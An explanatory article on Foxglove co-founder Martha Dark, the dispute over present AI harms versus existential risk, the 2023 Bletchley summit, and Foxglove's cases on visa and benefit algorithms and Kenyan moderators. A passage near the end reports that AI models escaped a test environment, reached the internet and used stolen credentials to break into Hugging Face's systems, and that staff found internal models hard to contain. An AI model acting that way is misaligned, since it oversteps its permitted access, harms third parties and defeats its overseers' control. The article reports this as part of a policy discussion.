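# Martha Dark on present AI harms and existential risk

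## Martha Dark, Foxglove and the dispute over which AI risks come first

Martha Dark is a co-founder and co-executive director of Foxglove, a British non-profit that sues and campaigns against governments and large technology companies over how they use technology. Her work deals mostly with present harms, which AI and automated systems already cause, such as software that sorts visa applicants by nationality and the trauma of content moderators, who review posts for companies like Facebook and remove those that break the rules. Other people who worry about AI care most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and politicians have argued over which of these problems governments should take up first. Dark's choice to work on present harms does not show what she thinks about extinction,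 and she has made no known public statement on it.

### How Foxglove began and how it works

Dark came to technology from human rights work. According to Foxglove's *Martha Dark, Director*, she was head of operations at Reprieve, a legal charity, and then held a senior post at Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. At Reprieve she met the lawyer Cori Crider, and they worked on national security abuses and the death penalty. Dark explained why they moved on in a July 2020 podcast interview, published in written form as Response-ability's *Martha Dark*. She said they had spent years preoccupied with the power of states and perhaps should have worried just as much about technology companies, which "hold more data about each of us than most states".

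Dark and Crider founded Foxglove in June 2019 with Rosa Curling, a public lawyer. Dark directs campaigns and day-to-day operations, and supports the casework. Crider co-directed the legal work and led on communications until she stepped back as a director in September 2024, when Foxglove announced that Dark and Curling would continue as co-executive directors. This matters when working out what Dark believes, because Crider was usually Foxglove's most quotable spokesperson on technology policy during its first five years.

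A Foxglove case often starts with a newspaper story or a tip from a partner organisation. Dark told Response-ability that the team then sends freedom of information requests, interviews people and asks technologists to explain the system. It also uses subject access requests, which oblige an organisation to hand over the data it holds on a person. If a public body still won't explain itself, Foxglove can turn to judicial review, in which a court decides whether the body acted lawfully. Crider told Novara Media in late 2020 that judicial review had become much more useful than freedom of information requests because it brings a duty to disclose evidence, whereas the government felt able to ignore the requests.

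The 2020 dispute over the NHS "datastore" combined an information request, a legal threat and a public campaign. In late March, as Covid-19 spread, the government announced in a blog post that it would pool health data with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and two data firms, Faculty and Palantir. Dark sent a freedom of information request within days and got no answer. The regulator had said it would relax enforcement during the pandemic, so Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy threatened to sue, while about 14,000 to 15,000 people joined a campaign for disclosure. The government emailed them the contracts just before they were due to file the lawsuit.

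Those contracts had originally given some of the companies intellectual property rights and permission to train their models on the data, but the government had changed those terms since Foxglove's first demands. Dark credits both the campaign and the legal threat for the disclosure. The order of events fits her account, though it can't show what officials would have done if nobody had asked.

Foxglove's *Areas of Work* has four headings: unfair government algorithms, the size and power of the largest technology companies, justice for technology workers, and the protection of NHS data. In 2020 Dark also named exports of surveillance technology, especially from Europe to sub-Saharan Africa. By late 2026 data centres had become Foxglove's most prominent issue, and it reported more than 60,000 signatures on a petition to ban harmful ones. Foxglove says in *Who We Are* that it goes to court because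 justice systems "can still hold power to account", but concedes that litigation is the wrong approach to some problems.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Foxglove's concerns are close to those of AI ethics, a research and campaigning tradition centred on fairness, rights, labour and accountability in systems already in use. Its members worry about hiring software that marks women down, or policing tools that reproduce racial bias. They want to restrain the ministries, employers and platforms that deploy such systems, mostly through familiar means such as discrimination law, data protection, audits, trade unions and limits on corporate power.

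AI safety is the research and policy tradition that aims to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. It focuses mainly on the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Safety advocates want technical research into keeping such models under control, testing before release and, in some cases, a halt to development. The explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports two of their best-known demands. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another safety organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

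In October 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders gave a much-simplified account of the dispute in *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security. They called the safety camp "doomsayers" and the ethics camp "reformers", and added a third group, "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. The labels favor the reformers, with whom they openly agree. Their description of the safety camp as fixed on the far-off future is also out of date, because people who now demand a ban on superintelligence do not think of it as a problem for a later century.

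Schneier and Sanders are more convincing when they say the argument is also "a contest about control and power", about how society distributes resources and whom it holds accountable. That helps explain the bitterness between people who want many of the same things. A campaigner who has spent years fighting a company over its treatment of workers has little reason to trust its executives when they ask governments for help with a future catastrophe, but that distrust doesn't settle whether the executives are right about the catastrophe.

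Many people worry about both present harms and existential risk. In August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians backed the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The letter urged the head of Google DeepMind to honour the company's safety commitments. Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner who supported the letter, commented that voluntary safety promises "only work if they're transparent". Foxglove makes much the same complaint about government algorithms. Schneier and Sanders write that a civilisation should manage "more than one problem at a time", and that someone who fears AI will kill people in future should still object to it exploiting them today.

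### Three claims that people run together

Critics of the focus on extinction make at least three claims. The *priority claim* is that governments should deal with present harms first. The *distraction claim* is that attention to existential risk draws attention away from present harms or helps companies avoid regulation. The *dismissal claim* is that existential risk from AI is not real or not worth serious attention.

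The priority claim doesn't depend on any view about the political effects of extinction talk or how likely extinction is. A lawyer might think that government should start with discriminatory visa software, because the victims are identifiable and the remedy is available this year. She might also think that extinction is a live possibility, and that researchers working on it take nothing away from her clients.

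Actual positions tend to be less clear-cut. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, makes the priority claim bluntly in its subtitle, which opposes focusing on "AGI and Longtermist Abstractions". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present choices. Loi and colleagues don't dismiss long-term risks, which they say AlgorithmWatch takes seriously along with current ones. But they complain that extreme positions undermine effective governance, which is close to the distraction claim.

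A civil society letter about the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit puts more weight on the argument that existential risk is a distraction. Its signatories, including UNI Global Union, called the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. The word "remote" comes close to dismissing these risks, though a remote risk can still be worth preparing for. The computer scientist Cal Newport does dismiss the danger in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, but he still wants outside intervention in the laboratories that pursue superintelligence.

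The claims also need different evidence. Evidence for the distraction claim would have to come from how legislators used their time or which rules companies escaped. The dismissal claim depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. A court victory over a visa algorithm supports neither claim. It shows that the harm was real and that the law could address it, which partly supports the priority claim but doesn't establish which risks should come first.

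### What Dark has said about technology

Dark gave the most general account of her outlook in *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, published by the European AI Fund, which supports civil society work on AI. The interview is undated, but Dark says in it that the former moderator Daniel Motaung had launched his case against Facebook "just this week", which places it in May 2022. Asked about risks and opportunities, she started with the opportunities, saying that "anyone can see the benefits" of the previous twenty years of technology. The problem she saw was that these benefits were unfairly distributed, and that powerful individuals, governments and platforms had the chance to amass wealth and power at everyone else's expense.

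Dark does not oppose AI as such. In the 2020 Response-ability interview, she praised systems that help farmers choose crops or help manage the effects of climate change. She also called government attempts to use algorithms for efficiency "brilliant", but objected that some of the systems were biased and that officials kept them secret. She was particularly concerned about automated decision-making, the use of software to make or strongly steer decisions about people, such as "who stays in prison", who gets a visa and who loses benefits. She wanted regulation, audits for bias and public debate for these decisions, and she doubted that companies would give up a profitable business model "without being made to do it".

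Dark went further when she spoke to Novara Media later in 2020, saying the important long-term question was "whether these systems should be used at all, and on what terms". Audits and disclosure can't settle that, since people may not want even an accurate, well-documented system. By 2022 she was also calling for a mass movement and for breaking up the technology giants.

In its introduction, the European AI Fund describes Foxglove's aims and calls it a "myth" that AI should be left to technical experts. Dark herself makes a compatible but narrower claim in the interview, that the people a system affects should have a meaningful say in its use.

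Dark came closest to ranking threats in the Novara Media profile, where she explained why she and Crider started Foxglove. She said they had felt that the unchecked power of huge platforms was "the biggest next threat to society, social justice, and democracy". In context, she was comparing this threat with the dangers from states that they had worked on at Reprieve, not ranking every danger technology poses. She did not compare it with extinction, and nothing suggests that she had extinction in mind.

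### The record and its gaps

Dark's public record consists of interviews and podcasts, a co-written article, comments to the press and joint letters. The joint texts are weaker evidence of her own views, since people sign letters they would have worded differently. Response-ability's *The podcast* lists two episodes with her, in July and December 2020. Response-ability's (2020) notes on the December episode cover NHS data, the profiling of children on YouTube, the visa and A-level grading algorithms, and Facebook's moderators. In a later episode of Computer Says Maybe, she discussed the NHS and Palantir. Its host, Alix Dunn, is a non-executive director of Foxglove, so she was interviewing a colleague and was unlikely to ask hard questions about Foxglove's priorities.

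This record contains no known statement by Dark on human extinction, superintelligence or AI safety as a field. Her silence is weak evidence that she disbelieves in existential risk. Her fullest interviews date from 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement of May 2023 made the subject routine for journalists, and her interviewers asked about cases. Litigation also narrows what an organisation talks about, because it needs a claimant, a defendant and a broken law, and a possible future catastrophe rarely provides all three.

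At least one safety campaigner thought Foxglove's methods might be useful for AI safety anyway. An anonymous, undated proposal, *Legal strategy with expert campaigning lawyers 'Foxglove'*, suggested a partnership to slow down AGI developers through legal action. It warned that Foxglove's likely ties to AI ethicists would require diplomacy. There is no sign that Foxglove took up the proposal, which shows only how one outsider saw the organisation.

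Foxglove entered the argument over AI safety in October 2023, when Crider objected in The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023) that the prime minister's summit had left out the role of monopoly in AI harms.

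## The 2023 AI Safety Summit and the claim that extinction talk distracts

Rishi Sunak's government held the summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, mostly from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI safety on the first day.

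The UK government deliberately kept the summit's agenda narrow. Its introduction for the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused on two dangers from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, but thought that national governments and existing international bodies could deal with those better. In a speech quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, Sunak called existential risk "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but added that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised.

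On 30 October, two days before the official summit, The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, convened a rival "People's Summit for AI Safety" in London. The organisers named four areas they thought Sunak was neglecting: privacy and online safety, jobs and monopoly, democracy, and discrimination. They wanted governments to break up monopolies, put privacy and safety first in regulation, and oversee AI aggressively for bias. They also wanted platforms to take emergency measures against AI-made election disinformation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees doesn't include Foxglove, although it does include the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which have similar concerns.

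### Crider's statement for Foxglove

Cori Crider, not Martha Dark, spoke for Foxglove at the People's Summit. She began with Molly Russell, a British teenager who died by suicide. A coroner had found in 2022 that toxic posts on Instagram contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and Crider pointed out that Instagram's algorithm had shown Russell those posts. Instagram's owner, Meta, said it would change, but in the week Crider spoke, more than 40 American states announced they were suing the company for endangering young people.

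Crider blamed weak competition. She said someone who cuts a hand on a faulty can-opener will probably buy another brand next time, but someone who sees a picture of self-harm on Instagram has nowhere else to go, because Meta and a handful of other companies own all the big platforms. Their profits are so large, she said, that they can "effectively ignore fines" and threats from competition regulators in smaller economies. She wanted Parliament to pass the Digital Markets Bill, which would give British regulators power over the technology monopolies, and she accused the companies' lobbyists of trying to water it down. She said Sunak should get the bill through intact "instead of rabbiting on about killer robots in Bletchley Park".

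Despite six months of government interest in frontier AI, Parliament passed the bill in May 2024 as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Ministers had first widened companies' right to appeal against fines. The Act lets the competition regulator set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology companies.

Competition plausibly explains part of what happened to Molly Russell, but Crider didn't show that it was the main part. Several platforms competing for teenagers' time might all use the same kind of algorithm. A government can also restrict what platforms recommend to children without breaking up any company. Parliament had completed the Online Safety Act, a law on harmful online content, four days before the People's Summit.

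Crider was right about the official agenda, since none of the summit's five objectives concerned competition, but the subject did come up at the meeting. According to the UK government's summary of the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the science roundtable warned of "the concentration of power we have seen with the internet". On the second day, Kak, of the AI Now Institute, told the summit that a few companies had accumulated data, computing power and talent because regulators were slow to act. An opinion article published afterwards, The Guardian's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, still complained that the meeting had produced nothing meaningful on reining in dominant corporations.

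Crider's only comment on extinction itself was the jibe about killer robots. Her tone was dismissive, but she was arguing about how a prime minister should spend his time. Someone who thought the danger was real but less urgent than monopoly could have made the same argument.

### The open letter and its "foundations"

On the same day, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak the open letter that called existential risks "remote". Open Rights Group, where Dark had once worked, coordinated it with the campaign group Connected by Data and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. The signatories wrote about people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode, and about biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They also objected that frontier systems came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

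It isn't clear whether Foxglove signed. Cantwell-Corn named many of the signatories in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, and so did Computer Weekly. Foxglove is on neither list, but both are incomplete.

Crider had offered the prime minister a choice between two uses of his time. The letter's signatories argued that the two overlapped, because dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", but they didn't explain how. Civil society groups that had got into Bletchley Park made the argument more fully in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They called for enforcement of existing law, independent testing of AI systems at every stage, legal liability, and sanctions that regulators could impose. They described action on today's harms as "critical groundwork" for later risks. The communique's signatories included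 the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks.

Some of these measures would also help address existential risk. A regulator with the power to demand independent tests could use it on a hiring tool or on a model that might help someone make a weapon. Other measures would help less. A government could enforce discrimination law perfectly and still not know how to contain a system that was trying to escape from a test environment.

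### How the distraction is supposed to work

The distraction claim assumes that politicians have limited time and money, and that AI companies would rather they spent both on distant dangers than on products already in use. According to the claim, the companies therefore encourage talk of catastrophe, governments respond with summits and research programmes, and rules for existing products come late or not at all.

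The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made this argument forcefully in Scientific American, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that corporate laboratories use pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their argument depends on the dismissal claim because they call the scenarios "imaginary". If a danger is imaginary, any time a minister spends on it is wasted, but if it is real, someone has to compare it with the other needs competing for that time.

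The Bletchley summit is good evidence that attention is limited. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers from frontier AI. The fourth covered harms to society and was chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who also spoke for the People's Summit. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank describes how Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made the critics' argument in a speech at the US embassy. If an elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

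But the emphasis on catastrophe didn't last. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) noted with approval that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in early 2025. The 2026 summit in New Delhi focused more broadly on "impact", according to the public relations magazine Influence (2026). If extinction talk dominated these meetings, it did so for little more than a year. Present harms didn't simply take its place, however, since an agenda of "action" and "impact" can include a lot of AI promotion.

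The evidence on budgets is weaker. Sunak said that his government had invested £100 million in a taskforce to evaluate the safety of AI models, more than any other country. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy for safety research. Neither figure shows that other work lost funding. That would require evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to, say, an equality regulator or a legal charity. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms, so at least some funders still supported it.

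### Do companies gain from fear of catastrophe?

Loi and colleagues suggest why companies might like distant risks. Profits are safe if AI stays controllable, and if it doesn't, humanity may be extinct and profits no longer matter. Either way, a company can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for nearer harms. The argument doesn't account for the possibility that fear of losing control leads a government, or the company itself, to hold back a valuable product, which would cost the company money straight away.

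In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The letter is hard to explain as marketing, but it doesn't rule out self-interest on the companies' part. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. That option would do little harm to the companies' business until someone used it.

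The word "frontier" offers better evidence of self-interest. Four AI companies launched an industry body in July 2023 and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this excludes everything already on sale. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described "frontier" as "an undefinable moving-target term". The UK government used a wider definition for its summit, covering models that "match or exceed" the best existing ones. This included the leading chatbots, but not most of the software that worried Crider and the open letter's signatories.

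### Did regulation come later because of it?

Sunak did say before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. He explained that he believed in encouraging innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He did not cite fear of extinction, and neither of his reasons depends on it.

Events under a later government give the distraction claim more support. In committee evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers had delayed their promised AI bill and described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A law with that scope would leave out the systems that already harm people, as critics of the summit had feared. But the delay also held up rules for frontier models. The witness also complained that a government plan set large ambitions for AI adoption but contained little about its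 risks. Eagerness for economic growth explains the neglect of both present harms and extinction risk better than fear of extinction does, since that fear would explain only the neglect of present harms.

Some regulation of present harms went ahead anyway. The Digital Markets Act is one example, and Influence reported in March 2026 that the government had promised to bring all AI chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The strong form of the claim, that extinction talk blocks rules for existing products, therefore doesn't fit the British record, though legislators might have done more without Bletchley.

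### What the survey experiments found

The best direct evidence concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions on a single subject, either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

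Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter. Reading about catastrophe raised the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. It did not reduce the capability rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June. The June increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested. Participants in June thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

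One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this, finding a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than its data justify. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

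Reading five headlines and answering a questionnaire can't reproduce the effect of months of news coverage, and the participants were not ministers deciding which bill to introduce. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

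The public may pay less attention to extinction than to other concerns about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and say the results support this. If they are right, extinction talk is more likely to distract officials and funders than the public.

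### Replies from the safety side

The AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped draft the May 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they responded to the charge that the statement was an industry ploy by pointing out that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Their main argument was that present harms and extinction risk have common causes.

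One cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan gave the example of a health system's algorithm meant to allocate care by need. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The other cause is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability, which leads organisations to deploy systems without enough checks. As remedies, Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts.

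Foxglove could support much of that list. An outside audit might have caught the health algorithm's error, and might also catch a frontier model learning to evade control. But monitoring large purchases of computing power would not have helped Molly Russell. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, so shared remedies reduce the competition for resources but don't end it.

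The philosopher Huw Price challenges the argument that concern about extinction can wait until the evidence is better. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could affect its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, people who want to set the danger aside need to be extraordinarily confident that they are right.

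An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts the point in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. Loi and colleagues distrust those probabilities, which come from polls of researchers rather than observed frequencies. They also object to multiplying a 1% chance by a nearly infinite number of future people, since the result will outweigh any present injustice.

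The second objection doesn't apply to Price's argument, which relies on the eight billion people alive now. The first is stronger, but if nobody can measure the probability, nobody can show that it is low enough to ignore. Price's rule is a good answer to the dismissal claim, but it can't settle how a government should divide its budget, so it doesn't refute the priority claim. Price himself wants people to work on both kinds of risk.

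### How the word "remote" has aged

In 2023, calling existential risk remote was close to the official view. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control agreed that current systems were "relatively easily controlled", because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long-term plans and could do little in the outside world. They added that nobody could rule out an existential threat from future models. As late as July 2025, Brookings published the view that general intelligence and superintelligence seemed "remote" and that there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even an ordinary technician's level.

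A year later OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Fortune reported that the models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the debates about these models. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

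OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost. The sources were anonymous, and losing control of a model in a test is a long way from human extinction. But "remote" can mean either far off or improbable. If it meant that loss of control was a problem for another generation, the claim is out of date. The probability of extinction remains disputed. Hugging Face's experience also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones, because a frontier model has now harmed a company.

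AlgorithmWatch published its position in September 2025, before these events, and some of it has dated. Loi and colleagues called superintelligence hypothetical and complained that people treated its arrival as a given. But their case against making it the *sole* focus doesn't depend on superintelligence being far away. They argue that people who assume it is coming discuss how to align it with human values and stop asking what kinds of AI they want, who should build it and under what constraints. Dark had asked a similar question about government algorithms in 2020. By November 2026, employees of the leading companies were asking whether to train the next models at all.

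Few people on the safety side openly ask for a sole focus on extinction risk. The 2023 extinction statement didn't, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded participants' view that work on frontier risks and on existing harms was "not mutually exclusive". Loi and colleagues reply that cooperation breaks down when one side's method always ranks extinction above everything else. They also think longtermists neglect a route to catastrophe in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to coordinate and can't respond to an existential threat. They call this route about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that their charge of bias against such complicated risks needs empirical research.

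## Court cases over government algorithms and content moderators' work

Martha Dark usually explains her worries about technology through Foxglove's cases. In her 2022 interview with the European AI Fund, she used a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications to show how governments hide automated decisions. When asked about her proudest achievement, she named a lawsuit that a former Facebook moderator had just launched in Kenya. Calling these cases "AI harm" uses the term broadly, because neither involves anything like a frontier model. The visa tool may have been quite simple software, and the moderators were doing work that software couldn't do well enough.

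### The visa-streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated each visa application red, amber or green to decide how closely officials should check it. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), caseworkers spent longer on red applications and had to justify any approval of one to a more senior officer. They approved about 99.5% of green applications and 48.59% of red ones.

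The Home Office kept a secret list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone from a country on the list automatically got a red rating. For everyone else, nationality could still combine with other factors to produce a red or amber rating. The department never disclosed how much each factor counted.

British law normally forbids discrimination by nationality, but the Equality Act lets ministers authorise closer checks on particular nationalities. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity that Foxglove represented, argued that ministers had authorised only a "more rigorous examination", whereas the Home Office's ratings were influencing the decisions themselves. A caseworker who opens a red file expects to find problems and may give more weight to anything suspicious. The official inspector of borders and immigration had written in 2017 that the system had become a "de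 facto decision-making tool".

Foxglove also pointed to the gap in approval rates. Red ratings might have caused the gap by prejudicing caseworkers, but the tool might also have been good at picking out weak applications. To find out, someone would have had to give caseworkers similar applications with different ratings, which would have required the Home Office's cooperation.

JCWI's other main argument was about how nationalities got onto the list. A nationality could qualify because many of its people had overstayed or worked illegally, but the Home Office also counted a refused visa as an "adverse event". Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for JCWI, described a feedback loop in which refusals helped put a nationality on the list, and the list produced red ratings, which led to more refusals. JCWI called the bias "self-amplifying", according to the immigration law service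 EIN.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply for visas each year, and 2% of those who get one overstay, whichever country they come from. Officials normally refuse 50 applicants in 1,000, but they refuse 400 in 1,000 from a nationality with a red rating. A nationality gets a red rating if it had more than 100 adverse events (refusals plus overstays) in the previous year. The first country has 50 refusals and 19 overstays every year, so it stays below the limit. In year 1, a courier loses some documents from the second country, so officials refuse 50 more of its applicants than usual.

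| Year | Second country's rating | Refusals | Overstays | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| 2 | Red | 400 | 12 | 412 |
| 3 | Red | 400 | 12 | 412 |

The second country's risk score more than triples, although its visitors are no more likely to overstay than the first country's. The second country will keep its red rating indefinitely, because the refusals alone put it over the limit. If officials counted only overstays, the lost documents would have made no difference.

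The real effect could have been much weaker or stronger than this, and nobody can calculate it without the Home Office's formula. The feedback loop doesn't require machine learning, since a spreadsheet and a list that officials update from time to time would be enough. UK Human Rights Blog nevertheless compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself using feedback on its results.

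The case never reached a full hearing. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers told Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and the change took effect on 7 August. The department promised to redesign the process by 30 October and to ignore nationality in the meantime. HuffPost UK reported that the department rejected the claim of racial discrimination.

Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls JCWI's case the "first successful judicial review" of a British government algorithm. JCWI got the tool stopped, but it had also asked the court to declare the tool unlawful. The Home Office withdrew the tool before the court ruled, so there is no judgment for later claimants to cite.

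### Secrecy and the benefit-fraud algorithm

Dark drew a general lesson from the visa case: "We can't challenge what we can't see." Someone who knows only that a caseworker refused her visa has no reason to suspect that software had already marked her application as risky. She also can't see that it marks other applicants from her country the same way, so she may blame her own paperwork. Claimants normally have to apply for judicial review within three months, so people who learn about a system years later may have missed the deadline.

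Dark told the European AI Fund that nobody knew the visa algorithm existed until 2019. That can't be literally true, since the inspector had criticised it two years earlier. This complicates her argument, because the Home Office kept using the tool for three years after an official report had identified the problem, and disclosure helps only if someone with the time and money to bring a challenge notices it.

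In 2021, Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) software that gives a risk score to people claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Dark said in 2022 that the algorithm targeted disabled people for fraud investigations in a "disproportionate, discriminatory way", and that the DWP kept refusing to explain how it worked.

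On 2 May 2025, the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People announced in *Help us fight the DWP’s secret benefits algorithm* that the case was over. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, a human caseworker reviews every case, and caseworkers receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing unfair targeting of disabled people.

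The evidence therefore did not support Dark's accusation about this algorithm, although Foxglove was relying on the DWP's own description of it. Foxglove still suspects that other DWP systems treat disabled people unfairly. But it published the finding even though it weakened its own campaign, and said that donors to the coalition's legal fund could ask for refunds.

The case still supports Dark's argument for openness. A group of disabled people spent more than three years trying to find out about a tool that may have been harmless. The DWP could have spared them the effort by publishing the same explanation before it introduced the algorithm, as Foxglove says it should have.

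Dark had welcomed one attempt to make this routine, the Cabinet Office's algorithmic transparency standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of the algorithms they use. The standard was voluntary when she spoke in 2022, and Foxglove was encouraging local councils to try it. In February 2024 the government said it would require central departments to use it.

Visa applicants could have learned from a published record that the streaming tool existed and used nationality. The record might not have revealed the feedback loop, which depended on a detail of how the Home Office defined an adverse event, so outsiders would still have needed the right to ask further questions.

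### Daniel Motaung and Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Dark and Catherine Bracy described the Kenyan cases in detail in a 2023 article for Stanford Social Innovation Review. Bracy is from TechEquity Collaborative, an American organisation that campaigns for better conditions for technology workers. They begin with Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate who flew to Nairobi in March 2019. He believed that Samasource, an outsourcing company now called Sama, had recruited him as an IT administrator. Instead he spent nine hours a day reviewing Facebook posts for about $1.50 an hour. The first video he remembers was a livestream of a beheading, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) soon afterwards.

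Several months into the job, Motaung began organising more than 100 colleagues to form a union, and Sama fired him. Motaung says he was fired for organising, which Sama disputes. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Sama accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues and of putting its relationship with Meta, Facebook's owner, at "great risk". The second accusation gives some support to Motaung's claim, since an outsourcing company might well fear losing a client if its workers unionised.

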